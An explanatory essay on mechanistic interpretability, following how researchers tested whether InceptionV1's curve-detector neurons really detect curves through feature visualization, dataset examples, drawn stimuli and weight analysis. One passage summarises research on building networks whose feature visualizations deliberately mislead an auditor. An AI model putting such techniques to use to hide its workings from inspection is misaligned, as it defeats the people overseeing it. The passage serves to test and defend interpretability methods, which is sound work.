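# How reverse-engineering a neural network tests what its internal activations mean

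## What does it mean to ask what an activation represents?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output, such as the name of an object or the next word. To do this, it computes many intermediate values, which researchers call activations. Researchers often say that an activation "represents" something, such as a curve, a dog, or the state of a game board. Engineers don't assign these meanings; they choose the form of the arithmetic, and a training procedure sets the numbers in it. A statement about what an activation represents is therefore a hypothesis that researchers have to test.

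This kind of study is called mechanistic interpretability, and its practitioners think of it as reverse engineering. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) compares a trained network to a compiled computer program, which runs but no longer contains the programmer's names for the variables. *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (Chris Olah, 2022) extends the comparison to activations, which correspond to the variables. Someone who reads the line y = x + 5 in a program can follow the addition without knowing whether x is a price or a temperature. Interpreting an activation poses the same problem, but a network has many thousands of these variables and no programmer who can explain what they mean.

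### Neurons, layers and receptive fields

The basic unit of a network is the neuron. It takes a list of numbers x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and adds one more constant, the bias:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

The sum z is the neuron's pre-activation. An activation function then converts z into the neuron's output. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero:

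a = max(0, z)

For example, a neuron might have two inputs, with weights of 2 and −1, and a bias of −1. Inputs of 3 and 2 give z = 6 − 2 − 1 = 3, and the activation is 3. Inputs of 1 and 2 give z = −1, and the activation is 0. Increasing an input raises z if its weight is positive and lowers z if its weight is negative. The weights and biases stay fixed after training, while the activations depend on the input.

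Neurons that share the same inputs form a layer, and each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs. The University of British Columbia's *Lecture Notes, Week 12* point out that without a nonlinear step such as the ReLU, a stack of layers could compute only linear functions, however many layers it had. The notes also offer a first reason to think that a neuron might detect something: its weighted sum measures how similar the input is to its list of weights. This is easy to picture for a neuron in the first layer, because its inputs are pixels and its weights form a small image. In later layers, the inputs are other neurons' activations, so we can understand the weights only as well as we understand those neurons.

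Networks for images usually have convolutional layers, in which each neuron has weights for only a small patch of the image, and the network applies those same weights at every position. A neuron connected to the whole of a 224 by 224 colour image would need 150,528 weights, three for each pixel. In an example from *Lecture 5* of Stanford's course on computer vision (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2025), a neuron with a 5 by 5 patch and three colour channels has 75 weights and a bias, and sliding it across a 32 by 32 image produces a 28 by 28 grid of activations. So "a neuron" in a convolutional network usually means one set of weights, with one activation for each position where the network applies it.

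The part of the image that can affect a given activation is its receptive field. Li and colleagues warn students not to confuse the receptive field in the input with the patch in the previous layer, which is much smaller. After L layers with patches K wide, the receptive field in the input is 1 + L(K − 1) pixels wide, so three layers of 3 by 3 patches give a receptive field 7 pixels wide. Most networks shrink the grid between some layers, which makes receptive fields grow much faster.

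### InceptionV1

Much of the early work on reading activations concerns a single network, which interpretability researchers mostly call InceptionV1. *Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) introduced it as GoogLeNet, an entry in that year's ImageNet challenge, a contest in sorting photographs into 1,000 categories. The network takes a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, has 22 layers with weights, and applies a ReLU after every convolution. The combined predictions of seven copies won the classification contest, and their top five missed the right answer on 6.67% of the test images.

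Szegedy and colleagues trained the network only on about 1.2 million photographs, each labeled with one of 1,000 categories. During training they attached two small extra classifiers to the middle of the network, but these had to predict the same categories. There were no labels for curves, edges or ears. Yet *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) describes a family of ten neurons in the network that respond to curved lines, each most strongly to a different orientation. They are in an early layer of 480 neurons, each applied on a 28 by 28 grid, so the layer produces 376,320 activations for a single photograph. The researchers named these neurons "curve detectors" and write that they "fell out of gradient descent", the procedure that adjusted the network's weights to predict the correct categories.

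In 2020 the online journal Distill began the Circuits thread, a series of articles intended to go through the network InceptionV1 neuron by neuron. InceptionV1 was already old by then, but its size made it attractive. A group could feasibly study all of its roughly 10,000 neurons, though that would be a lot for one person.

### Features, directions and circuits

The series opened with *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), which supplied most of the vocabulary. *Zoom In* defines a feature as "a scalar function of the input", that is, any rule that assigns one number to each image. A direction is a weighted combination of the neurons in one layer, for instance 0.6 times one neuron's activation plus 0.8 times another's. A single neuron is the simplest case. Olah and colleagues allow for combinations because some neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated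 things, and a mixture of neurons may then be easier to understand than any one of them.

A circuit, in the essay's sense, is a set of features in the network and the weights that connect them. If two features are single neurons in neighbouring layers, their connection is the weight between them. If they are directions d₁ and d₂ in those layers, the connection is d₁Wd₂ᵀ, where W is the table of weights between the two layers. In a convolutional layer, each connection is a small grid of weights, one for each relative position.

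With these terms Olah and colleagues put forward three claims:

- Features are the fundamental units of neural networks; they correspond to directions, and people can study and understand them rigorously.
- Weights connect features into circuits, which people can also study and understand rigorously.
- Similar features and circuits form in different networks and for different tasks.

They called all three speculative. They modeled the list on three claims about cells that the biologist Theodor Schwann made in 1839. Two of his claims lasted and the other turned out badly wrong, but they thought it useful to state a strong view even at that risk. They had only anecdotal evidence that features recur across networks, having noticed a couple of simple features in several vision models.

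The definition of a feature is too broad to support the first claim. Any function of the image counts, including the average of a car detector and a cat detector. Olah later objected to the definition for this reason, and admitted that a satisfying one is surprisingly hard to give. Defining a feature as a property that people can put into words leaves out anything that a network computes but humans have no concept for. He preferred to think of features as the independent units into which a layer's activations decompose, a definition he described as fuzzier. Most of the literature uses a sense between these, in which a feature is a property that the network computes from its input and carries somewhere in its activations.

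The 2020 essay also has a narrower term. A "meaningful feature" is one that really tracks some property of the input that people can put into words, even if noisily. Olah and colleagues give curves and floppy ears as examples. Researchers disagreed about whether networks contain many of these. Some thought it nearly obvious that they exist. Others suspected that vision networks rely mainly on texture or on patterns that people cannot perceive, and that people had misread the neurons with appealing labels. After what they describe as thousands of hours of looking at neurons, Olah and colleagues thought that the typical one is understandable. They also noticed that the two camps lacked the words to distinguish an object detector from a texture detector that happens to correlate with an object.

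That missing distinction matters because the essay defines a meaningful feature only in terms of the input, while its opening pages describe circuits as "meaningful algorithms corresponding to facts about the world". A photograph is different from the scene it shows, and a neuron could correspond to one much more reliably than to the other.

### What "this neuron represents curves" can mean

A photograph reaches the output of a vision network through a chain of steps:

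scene → camera → pixels → activations → output

In *Use and usability*, a group of philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describe nearly the same chain for brains and machines, from the world to sensory input to internal state to use. Someone who says a neuron represents curves may be referring to any link in this chain.

The most modest reading describes only how the neuron's activation depends on the pixels. The activation is high when the neuron's receptive field contains a curved line at the right orientation, and low otherwise. The curve here is an input property, a pattern in the numbers that the network receives. The evidence comes from choosing images and recording the neuron's activation, as the curve experiments did at length.

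A stronger reading adds that later layers use the activation as a sign that a curve is present. This does not follow from the neuron's response to images. It depends on how later layers are connected to the neuron. For example, neurons that respond to circles or spirals have weights that combine several curve detectors in a suitable arrangement. Baker and colleagues stress that a state can carry relevant information in an easily readable form and still have no effect on anything the system does. Information can also reach later stages and cause errors there. Their example is a person wearing prism glasses that flip the visual image, who at first reaches left for an object on the right, even though their visual system carries as much information about the object's location as anyone else's. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, accordingly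 treat the causes of a component's activity and its downstream effects as separate things to explain.

The phrase can also mean that the neuron stands for something in front of the camera, such as the rim of a cup or the boundary of a wheel. This is a claim about a world property, and it depends on the camera as well as the network. It also allows the neuron's response to be mistaken. A strong response to an arc printed on a T-shirt is correct if the neuron represents curved lines in the image, but a mistake if it represents the curved edges of solid objects. The weights are the same under both descriptions, and philosophers have proposed several theories of content to explain what would decide between them.

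Neuroscience has long had the same ambiguity. Certain cells in the primary visual cortex respond to a bright patch next to a darker one at a particular angle, and textbooks call them edge detectors. Baker and colleagues observe that such a cell could represent an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects, or a small element of a texture. If "represents" only requires a reliable correlation, the cell plausibly represents all three at once.

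Part of the confusion arises because disciplines use the word "representation" differently. Machine learning researchers commonly call any layer's activations a representation of the input, since they are a function of it. Engineers then ask whether one representation is better than another, but rarely whether it should count as a representation at all. Neuroscientists often require more, for example that a simple decoder can recover the property from the activity, or that stimulating the cells changes what an animal does. Philosophers tend to reserve the word for states that guide behaviour and can be wrong, and some add that the state must have been selected for its role. These are only tendencies, and when Baker and colleagues held an informal poll at a neuroscience conference in 2024, the answers were spread out. Some researchers thought about representation in a more demanding sense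 than the one they used in their publications, but nobody reported the reverse. Their paper does not rank the senses, which seems right as long as writers say which one they mean. Problems arise when writers use evidence for a correlation to support a conclusion about use, or about the world, that nobody has tested.

### Known pixels, inferred world

Researchers can study how inputs produce activations more completely in an artificial network than in a brain. The input to InceptionV1 is a list of 150,528 numbers, and the researcher has all of them. The weights are also known, so the researcher can calculate any activation for any image, change one pixel, and calculate it again. Voss and colleagues note that even a complete map of the connections in a brain would show only which weights are not zero, without their sizes or signs. In an artificial network, researchers can inspect every weight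 and activation, and the difficulty is working out what the values represent.

Even with complete access to a network, no one can test it on every possible input. If each number in an image can take 256 values, the count of possible images has more than 362,000 digits. Olah responds that the weights are a finite description of what the network does on all of them, just as a program's code describes its behaviour on inputs that nobody has run. InceptionV1 has about 6.8 million weights, which is too many to read casually but vastly fewer than the number of possible images.

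Szegedy and colleagues print two photographs from the contest, one of a Siberian husky and one of an Eskimo dog, to show that telling some categories apart takes an expert. The pixel values of both pictures are beyond dispute, but a person judged which breed each one showed, from the photograph or from other knowledge, and wrote it down as a label. The network's only information about each dog came from the pixels and, during training, a signal derived from that label.

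Many experiments use images that depict no scene. A researcher can draw a curve with software to vary its radius while holding everything else fixed. Drawn curves are excellent evidence about which pixel patterns activate a neuron, because the researcher controls the pattern completely. But they depict no object, such as a cup or a wheel, so they cannot show by themselves that the neuron represents an object's edge.

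## How do chosen images test whether a neuron detects curves?

Cammarata and colleagues studied one of the ten neurons in the curve family, 3b:379 (neuron 379 in layer 3b), in the most detail. They chose curves partly because skeptics might accept curve detectors, which are only a modest step beyond the edge detectors that researchers widely agree exist in the first layer of a vision network. Curves are also easy to draw with software. The group expected to need a week to understand the ten neurons, but spent months on them.

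They suspected that people who disagree about whether a neuron "detects curves" often have different claims in mind, so they separated four:

- Causality: the neuron responds to curves themselves, rather than to something that tends to appear alongside them.
- Generality: it responds to curves of many sizes, whatever their colour, brightness or texture.
- Purity: it has no other meaningful function.
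- Family: the ten neurons together cover every orientation.

Olah and colleagues list seven arguments that these neurons are curve detectors, four using images and three using the weights. The four image arguments are about how activations depend on the image, so they belong to the modest reading of "represents", in which a curve is a pattern of pixels.

### Causality

One way to find out what a neuron responds to is to construct an image that activates it as strongly as possible. Researchers call this feature visualization. A program starts with random noise, calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the neuron's activation, changes the pixels so as to increase it, and repeats this many times. If f(x) is the neuron's activation for an image x, the program is searching for

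x* = argmax f(x)

An unconstrained search tends to produce an image that looks like noise, so researchers usually constrain the search, for example by cropping the image at random at each step.

Every time Cammarata and colleagues had a program construct a picture that strongly activated a curve detector, the picture showed a curve. Olah and colleagues argue that this establishes a causal link between the curve and the activation, since the program added everything in the picture to raise the activation. The argument is sound for the constructed picture but weaker for photographs, because a neuron that responds most to one pattern may also respond to others.

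The pictures also show opposite colours on the two sides of the curve and short lines sticking out from it at right angles, an effect the researchers call combing. They considered several explanations for combing, but none stood out. Everyday round objects often have lines that meet the curve at right angles, as spokes meet the rim of a wheel. The neurons might also help to detect fur, or combing might be a side effect of a convenient way to build a curve detector. Combing also occurs in networks trained on other photographs, and neuroscientists who ran a similar search on a cell in a macaque's visual cortex found that one of its strongest stimuli was a circle with lines sticking out.

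For the next test, Cammarata and colleagues ran photographs from ImageNet through the network and collected those that activated 3b:379 most strongly. The images reliably contained curves at the expected orientation, but many were pictures of clocks, so the neuron might have been a clock detector. An activation is one number for the whole patch of image in the receptive field, so it doesn't show which part of the patch caused it.

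To check, they used attribution, which divides an activation among its causes. A neuron's pre-activation is a weighted sum, so the attribution to input i is wᵢaᵢ, its activation multiplied by its weight. For 3b:379, the inputs are neurons in the previous layer, 3a. Suppose a neuron at the rim of the clock has an activation of 4 and a weight of 3, while a neuron that responds to the numerals has an activation of 10 and a weight of 0.1. The rim neuron adds 12 to the sum and the numeral neuron adds 1, even though the numeral neuron is more active.

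There are too many of these products to read one by one, so the researchers turned them into pictures. They applied feature visualization to all the 3a neurons at once, weighting each by the absolute value of its attribution so that the pictures would also include patterns that lowered the activation. The pictures showed the curves in the photographs, and the researchers concluded that curves had activated the neuron and that the clocks were incidental.

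This is good evidence against the clock hypothesis, with two reservations. First, the weighted sum is not quite exact for this neuron. InceptionV1 connects 3a to it through an intermediate step with its own ReLU, and Olah and colleagues acknowledge that their usual way of combining the weights ignores that ReLU. Second, when 3b:379 is active, the largest positive terms necessarily come from 3a neurons with positive weights, and most of these are themselves early curve and line detectors. A picture made from them will tend to contain curves even if something else in the photograph activated them. Attribution therefore leaves open what activated the 3a neurons. A plain drawn arc, with no clock nearby, is a more direct test.

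### How far to trust feature visualization

Feature visualization has attracted more criticism than any other of these methods. The most thorough comes from *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), in which Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues first built networks that produce misleading visualizations. In one experiment, they built a replacement for InceptionV1's feather output unit. It copied the original unit when the input was a photograph, but copied a donut unit when the input was the kind of synthetic image that arises during visualization. A small classifier, trained to distinguish the two kinds of image, controlled the switch. Visualizing the new unit would show donuts, although it responded to photographs of feathers. After they had done this to the entire last layer, the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

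A second trick, which needs no classifier, relies on visualizations activating units far more strongly than photographs do. Geirhos and colleagues gave another network, ResNet-50, extra units that stay at zero for photographs but dominate during visualization. The visualizations of all 512 units in one layer then looked nearly the same, and the network's accuracy didn't change.

These tricks matter to an auditor who receives a network from someone with a motive to hide things, but they aren't a realistic worry for InceptionV1 as Szegedy and colleagues trained it. In the same paper, though, Geirhos and colleagues also tested the unmodified network. If a visualization of the "cat" output explains how the network handles cats, it should activate roughly the same neurons as photographs of cats do. They measured this in each layer, on a scale where 1 is the similarity between photographs of the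 same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. Through the first two thirds of the layers, the visualizations scored close to 0, meaning that their activations were about as different from those for cat photographs as the activations for pictures of flowers or pizza would be.

The paper also has a mathematical argument. Suppose someone knows a neuron's largest and smallest possible activations, f_max and f_min, and wants to predict its activation for a new image. Guessing the midpoint every time will never be wrong by more than

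(f_max − f_min) / 2

Geirhos and colleagues prove that for neural networks in general, seeing the two images that produce these extremes can't guarantee a smaller error. For any prediction method and any such function, there is another function with the same extremes, at the same images, for which the method is wrong by at least this much. Guarantees exist only for very simple functions, such as a straight line in one variable. This is a worst case over all possible networks, so we can't infer from it how often visualizations of trained neurons mislead. But it does show that we can learn little about the rest of a function from its peak unless we know something else about it.

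*Feature Accentuation* (2024) offers a partial repair. Instead of noise, *Feature Accentuation* (2024) starts from a photograph x₀ and subtracts a penalty when the image drifts too far from it:

f(x) − λ‖f_ℓ(x) − f_ℓ(x₀)‖

Here f_ℓ(x) is the list of activations in a chosen layer, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The resulting images follow nearly the same path through the network as photographs of the class. On average, they resemble those photographs more than the photographs resemble each other. This is partly because the penalty directly rewards activations close to those of a real photograph. Geirhos and colleagues had already warned that passing their test is necessary for trust but doesn't guarantee it. The method can also add details that the network hadn't detected in the original image. When the researchers increased the "school bus" output for a picture of an iguana, bus-like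 details appeared. They recommend using attribution to hide changes in parts of the image that didn't contribute to the activation.

Other experiments tested whether visualizations help people predict a unit's activation. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues reasoned that someone who knows what causes a unit to activate should be able to predict the effect of covering part of an image. They showed participants two copies of a photograph, each with a different square covered, and asked which copy would activate a unit of InceptionV1 more strongly. Participants with no information about the unit were right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Those who had seen its feature visualizations were right about 67% of the time, but those who had instead seen photographs that strongly activate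 the unit did just as well. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualizations* (2020), several of the same researchers asked participants which of two photographs would activate a unit more. Seeing examples of strongly activating photographs helped participants more than seeing feature visualizations did.

None of this directly tests the visualizations of 3b:379. Geirhos and colleagues ran their comparison on output units at the end of the network, whereas 3b is an early layer. Zimmermann and colleagues took their units from InceptionV1's 3 by 3 and pooling branches, while the curve detectors in 3b are concentrated in a 5 by 5 branch, as *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) notes. Visualizations may be more reliable for simple features in early layers. Still, the criticism weakens the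 first test as evidence. Geirhos and colleagues advise researchers to use feature visualization to explore, not to confirm, and always to combine it with dataset examples. In the curve study, feature visualization is best treated as the source of the hypothesis, with confirmation left to the other tests.

### Generality

ImageNet contains curves of almost every kind, but nobody has recorded their radius or orientation. Cammarata and colleagues therefore rendered their own curves, varying the radius and orientation in small steps, and plotted the neuron's activation for each combination as a heatmap.

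The idea of testing neurons with chosen images comes from visual neuroscience, where researchers have long used drawn stimuli, and in particular from experiments on cells that respond to curves. Pasupathy (2006), in *Neural basis of shape representation in the primate brain*, describes a typical experiment. Pasupathy and a colleague recorded from 152 cells in macaque area V4, an intermediate stage of the visual system, while showing the animals 156 simple shapes. Most were angles and curves, some sharp and some smooth, that pointed in one of eight directions. Each shape appeared five times, for half a second each time. About a third of the cells responded strongly and systematically to particular angles or curves.

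The experimenters had to choose their shapes carefully because they could study each cell for only an hour or two. Even a patch of 10 by 10 pixels, each either on or off, allows 2¹⁰⁰ images. A researcher with an artificial network can't try every image either, but can draw thousands of curves and measure the neuron's exact activation for each without averaging over repetitions.

The drawn curves activated 3b:379 very strongly, with the best of them reaching up to 24 standard deviations above the neuron's average on ImageNet. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, which reuses the test, also reports its results in standard deviations to show how unusual such responses are. Positive activations thin out exponentially, which is slower than in a normal distribution. A response of 24 standard deviations is therefore less improbable than it would be under a normal distribution, but it is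 still extreme for a bare line drawing.

The neuron responded to curves with a wide range of radii as long as the orientation was right. It responded to a wider range of orientations for tight curves than for gentle ones, which makes the heatmap triangular. The researchers explain that a tight curve contains many orientations, and a circle contains all of them, whereas a very gentle curve is almost a straight line. The neuron still responded when they varied the colours and filled in some of the shapes, so it doesn't need a particular colour or texture that curved objects in ImageNet happen to have.

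The strongest evidence against the claim is in the same heatmap. Its triangles contain thin wisps where a barely visible change in a curve's orientation or radius moves the activation by several standard deviations. The researchers call the curve detectors fragile and report the same problem in other neuron families, as early as the network's second layer. They varied only two properties, but an image has thousands of pixels that could each vary, so they suspected that small changes chosen to disrupt a curve detector's response would produce much worse cases. The claim of generality thus holds for broad changes in size and colour, but the neuron responds much less consistently than a person would to two nearly identical curves.

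Drawn shapes may also be too unlike photographs to reveal how a unit normally behaves. Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair (2018), in *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, applied the macaque method to AlexNet, an earlier image classifier. They rotated 51 closed shapes from the V4 experiments to make 362 images, and showed these to 22,096 units. In the convolutional layers, the shapes produced at least as wide a range of activations as photographs did, but in the last few layers the range was only a third to a half as wide. If InceptionV1 is similar, drawings are a fair test of an early neuron like 3b:379 but a poorer test of a dog detector near the output.

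Pospisil and colleagues summarized each unit's responses with a simple model in which the unit has a preferred curvature at a preferred position on a shape's outline. The model fit many units about as well as it fits good V4 cells. To check that it couldn't fit arbitrary responses, they shuffled each unit's responses among the shapes, and 99% of units then had a correlation with the model below 0.07. They also tested a network with random weights. Only about 14% of its units reached a correlation of 0.5, and none came near the best units in the trained network. The architecture alone therefore doesn't account for the trained network's selectivity for curves.

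Neuroscientists have had to answer the same objection about their own drawings. *How Invariant Feature Selectivity Is Achieved in Cortex* reports that later experiments with natural images also found V4 cells that respond to curved segments. Tests with the same images in an earlier visual area suggested that cells there respond to straight lines instead, so the curves weren't an artefact of the images.

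### Purity

Showing that a neuron detects nothing but curves is harder. Feature visualization gives a first indication, because a program can optimize several images at once to activate the neuron and to differ from one another. InceptionV1 has a polysemantic neuron in a later layer, 4e:55, whose visualizations show cats' faces, furry legs and the shiny fronts of cars. When Cammarata and colleagues optimized for variety in the same way with the curve detectors, they still got only curves. So these neurons probably don't respond about equally to two unrelated things. But they could still respond more weakly to something else, which a search for the images that activate them most would miss.

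So they looked at the whole range. Across ImageNet, 3b:379 has an average pre-activation of about −200, and it fires, meaning that its activation is above zero, in about 11% of cases. They sampled images at random from each level of activation and laid them out in order:

| Response of 3b:379 | What the images mostly contain |
|---|---|
| Strongly positive | Curves like the one in the feature visualization |
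| Weakly positive | Imperfect curves: too flat, slightly rotated, or with some other defect |
| Near zero, before the ReLU | Straight lines, images with no arc, some curves about 45 degrees off |
| Strongly negative, before the ReLU | Curves more than 45 degrees from the preferred orientation |

The gradual change suggests that weak responses come from worse examples of curves, not from a second kind of stimulus. But people who expect to see curves may see them where there are none, so Nick Cammarata labeled more than 800 images by hand without seeing their activations. He drew equal numbers of images from successive bands of activation and sorted them into four groups: curves, imperfect curves, unrelated images, and opposing curves, which are more than 45 degrees from the neuron's preferred orientation. When he compared the labels with the activations, the groups separated cleanly, and nearly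 all the images with strong activations were curves.

The procedure prevents the activation from swaying the labeler, but it doesn't remove every bias, since he helped write the article and knew what the neuron was supposed to do. The labels were also noisy. After hundreds of images, he began to see afterimages of curves and had trouble telling faint curves from illusions. He had put many images that activated the neuron in the "unrelated" group, and when the team examined these with attribution, they found subtle curves that he had missed. The team suggests that in such cases the neuron is a better curve detector than a person. That may be true, but the attribution pictures come from curve-related neurons in 3a, so they can't show on their own whether a faint curve was really there.

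A larger difficulty is that strong activations are many orders of magnitude rarer than weak ones. When we account for this, most of the images that a person would label as curves activate 3b:379 weakly or not at all. Mismatched orientation can't explain this, because an image counted as a curve only if its orientation matched the neuron's.

The usual scores for a detector are precision, the share of its detections that are correct, and recall, the share of real cases that it finds. Cammarata and colleagues left these out because labeling errors would dominate the recall. Suppose that one of 1,000 image patches contains a clear curve, and that the neuron responds strongly to that patch and stays silent on 890 of the others. If the labeler mistakenly sees a curve in 1% of the silent patches, he will add about nine false curves to the one real one, and the measured recall will be about 10% even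 though the neuron missed no curves.

They used the contribution to expected value instead. A neuron's expected value is its average activation, in which each level a counts in proportion to its probability p(a):

E[a] = Σ a · p(a)

Each activation level a contributes a · p(a) to the total. If 100 patches in 1,000 have an activation of 1, ten have an activation of 20 and the rest have zero, the strong activations are a tenth as common as the weak ones but contribute 200 of the total of 300. The researchers use this measure because later layers multiply the activation by a weight, so larger activations have more effect on what the network does. They call it conservative because some later steps keep only the largest activation in a neighbourhood.

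By this measure, curves and imperfect curves make up 55% of what 3b:379 passes on. The researchers attribute the other 45% to labeling errors and to noisy images that cause the neuron to misfire. That's plausible, but 45% is a large share to attribute to error, and it could include a rare second function. The measure also doesn't count the curves that the neuron misses. The drawn curves partly address this by showing that the neuron responds reliably to clean curves at the right orientation, apart from the wisps. How well it detects the messier curves in photographs remains unclear.

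The last test of purity checks whether the neuron responds to any shape with an edge at the right orientation, rather than to curves specifically. It might, because it tolerates many radii and even responds partially to straight edges within a narrow band of orientations. Pasupathy addressed the same question for one cell in V4 by noting that many of the shapes that barely affected the cell contained the same edge orientations as the shapes that affected it most.

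Cammarata and colleagues drew angles, each made of two straight lines, and varied their orientation as they had with the curves. The neuron responded weakly when either line ran along the tangent of its preferred curve. It responded most when both lines fitted the curve, which is where the angle most resembles it. They then rounded the corner in steps until the angle became a smooth arc, and the strongest activation rose at each step. An edge detector should not respond more as the corner becomes rounder, so this rules out fairly decisively that the neuron is one. The researchers acknowledge that angles are only one alternative, and nobody can draw every possible shape. *Clustered functional domains for curves and corners in cortical area V4* reports a similar distinction in the macaque brain, where smoothness is the main difference between the shapes that activate "curve" cells and those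 that activate "corner" cells.

Combining these tests is most clearly useful for neuron 4a:406, in the next layer of InceptionV1, where drawings alone would have been misleading. Judged by its responses to drawings, it looks like a detector for upward-facing curves that also responds, confusingly, at two other angles. The photographs that activate it contain the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle. Cammarata and colleagues concluded that it is better described as a detector of tilted circles in three dimensions, but conceded that choosing between an abstract shape and a familiar object is partly a judgement call at this depth in the network.

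### Family

Cammarata and colleagues again began with photographs that strongly activate one curve detector. They rotated the photographs gradually and recorded the activations of the whole family of curve detectors. Each neuron's response rose and fell smoothly around its preferred orientation, and as one neuron stopped responding, the next one started. Neuroscientists call a plot of response against orientation a tuning curve. Olah and colleagues credit the neuroscientist Brian Wandell with pressing them on tuning curves and the importance of families.

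Rotating a photograph changes the orientation of a curve but not its colours or the object it belongs to. If a neuron detected clocks, there would be no obvious reason for it to stop firing and its neighbour to start when a photograph of a clock was rotated. Joint tuning therefore also supports the causal claim, and it shows that the ten neurons detect rotated versions of one pattern rather than ten different things that all involve curves.

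The researchers also tested the neurons with drawings. They plotted the response to each orientation on a circle, so that each neuron appears as a petal pointing in its preferred direction. The petals are clean in layer 3b, but curve detectors in earlier layers have a second, fainter petal on the opposite side, which the researchers call an echo. There are gaps between some of the petals, and *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) describes the family's coverage of the circle as coarse.

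Researchers later reused the drawings and the plots. In *Curve Circuits* (2021), the same group used drawn curves to compare InceptionV1's neurons with a hand-built imitation. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) applied the circular plots to curve detectors in vision transformers, a newer type of network that divides an image into patches. For each orientation, the researchers drew curves of varying curvature in every patch and plotted the feature's highest activation. Such a plot shows which orientations a feature responds to, but it can't replace the slower tests of purity because it doesn't show how the feature would respond to an angle or a photograph.

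## What do the weights show that test images cannot?

Image tests only sample a neuron's behaviour, while its weights, together with the layers below, determine its response to every possible image. A researcher who can read the weights can check whether the label "curve detector" fits how the network computes the neuron's activation.

### Starting from the pixels

Researchers often display a first-layer neuron's weights as a small coloured picture. Before the Circuits project, they rarely looked at the weights of later layers, which mean little until someone knows what the neurons in the previous layer respond to. *Visualizing Weights* describes the project as the first, to its authors' knowledge, to map weights between hidden layers to meaningful algorithms.

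The argument from weights moves up the network one layer at a time, much like a mathematical proof by induction. Suppose researchers know what every neuron in one layer responds to. For a neuron j in the next layer, the pre-activation at position p is

z_j(p) = b_j + Σ_i Σ_δ W_ji(δ) · a_i(p + δ)

Here a_i(p + δ) is the activation of neuron i at a position shifted by δ, W_ji(δ) is the weight for that shift, and b_j is the bias. The researchers know what each activation on the right-hand side means and the value of each weight, so the formula describes what neuron j computes in terms they already understand. They can compare this description with the label they gave the neuron after looking at images. The process starts with the pixels, which need no interpretation, and neuron j then becomes one of the understood inputs for the layer above.

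Researchers don't work strictly from the bottom up, however. In the 2020 talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah divided the job into two steps, understanding all the neurons correctly and then understanding the weights that connect them. His group first labeled neurons at many depths, mostly with feature visualizations, and then looked at the weights between them. This makes the weights a check on the labels. If a supposed curve detector got most of its input from neurons for green and for fur, something would be wrong with at least one of the labels. A whole set of wrong labels could still happen to fit together, so it helps to be able to trace them back to pixels.

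A recent experiment with a language model illustrates how much depends on the layers between a network's input and output. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 every weight of several small image classifiers as plain text, with no tools and no way to run the networks. Each network had about 125,000 parameters, and the prompt identified the input channels as red, green and blue. Claude's arithmetic was accurate at the input and output ends. For example, in networks that classify small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset, it found the pattern in the output weights that separates vehicles from animals.

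But the model reported that it had only sampled the middle layers, and it filled in the missing meanings from familiar datasets. It described one network as a classifier of animal photographs, although that network classified satellite images with 99.57% accuracy. When Ahmed moved the vehicle categories to other outputs, the model still grouped those outputs correctly but named them in CIFAR-10's usual order, so it labeled the airplane output "bird".

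These were mostly single runs with one model. Ahmed set out to examine a report by Takehi and colleagues that another model, GPT-6 Astra, can read and write weights directly, but doesn't claim to refute it. In that report, GPT-6 Astra identified which game a small network played by reading the network's weights. But Ahmed points out that the prompt stated what each input channel stood for, such as the player or the obstacles, and that the first layer's weights mapped directly onto positions in the game.

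### From edges to curves

The chain from pixels to the curve detectors in 3b is short enough to follow, with only five main steps.

The first layer of InceptionV1 consists mostly of neurons that compare colours and of Gabor filters. A Gabor filter has stripes of positive and negative weights, so it responds to an edge at one angle and one position. Gabor filters usually come in pairs whose weights are negatives of each other. If one has a pre-activation of z for some patch, its partner has −z (leaving out the biases). Some neurons in the second layer have positive weights for both members of a pair, and compute roughly

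max(0, z) + max(0, −z) = |z|

Some neurons respond to an edge regardless of which side is darker. An experiment with drawings could show only that the network ignores this property, whereas the weights show how it comes to do so.

Neurons in the third layer combine edges from neighbouring positions. If the edges continue in the same direction, the neuron detects a line, and if they gradually turn, it detects a tiny curve. *Curve Detectors* describes two kinds of curve neuron in this layer. One responds most to several nested curves of increasing radius, and the researchers believe it helps later curve detectors tolerate many radii. The other responds to a line with shorter lines sticking out of it, and contributes to the combing in later neurons. The tolerance for many radii and the combing were both puzzling in the image tests of 3b:379, and both have precursors two layers earlier.

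Layer 3a has early curve detectors. The full curve detectors in layer 3b, which respond to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels, get most of their input from these and from line detectors. Olah and colleagues looked most closely at the connections from early to full curve detectors. The connection from one early detector to one full detector is a 5 by 5 grid of weights. When the two neurons prefer similar orientations, the large positive weights form an arc with the same shape as the curve that the full detector prefers, surrounded by small negative weights or zeros.

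Their explanation is that the full detector responds to "tangent curves". Any short stretch of a large curve is itself a small curve pointing in nearly the same direction. The arc of weights adds up evidence for these short stretches at the places where a large curve would put them. The details fit this explanation. If the early detector is rotated slightly relative to the full one, its weights are often stronger on the side of the arc where the curve runs in the early detector's preferred direction. If its preferred orientation is opposite to the full detector's, its weights are negative all along the arc.

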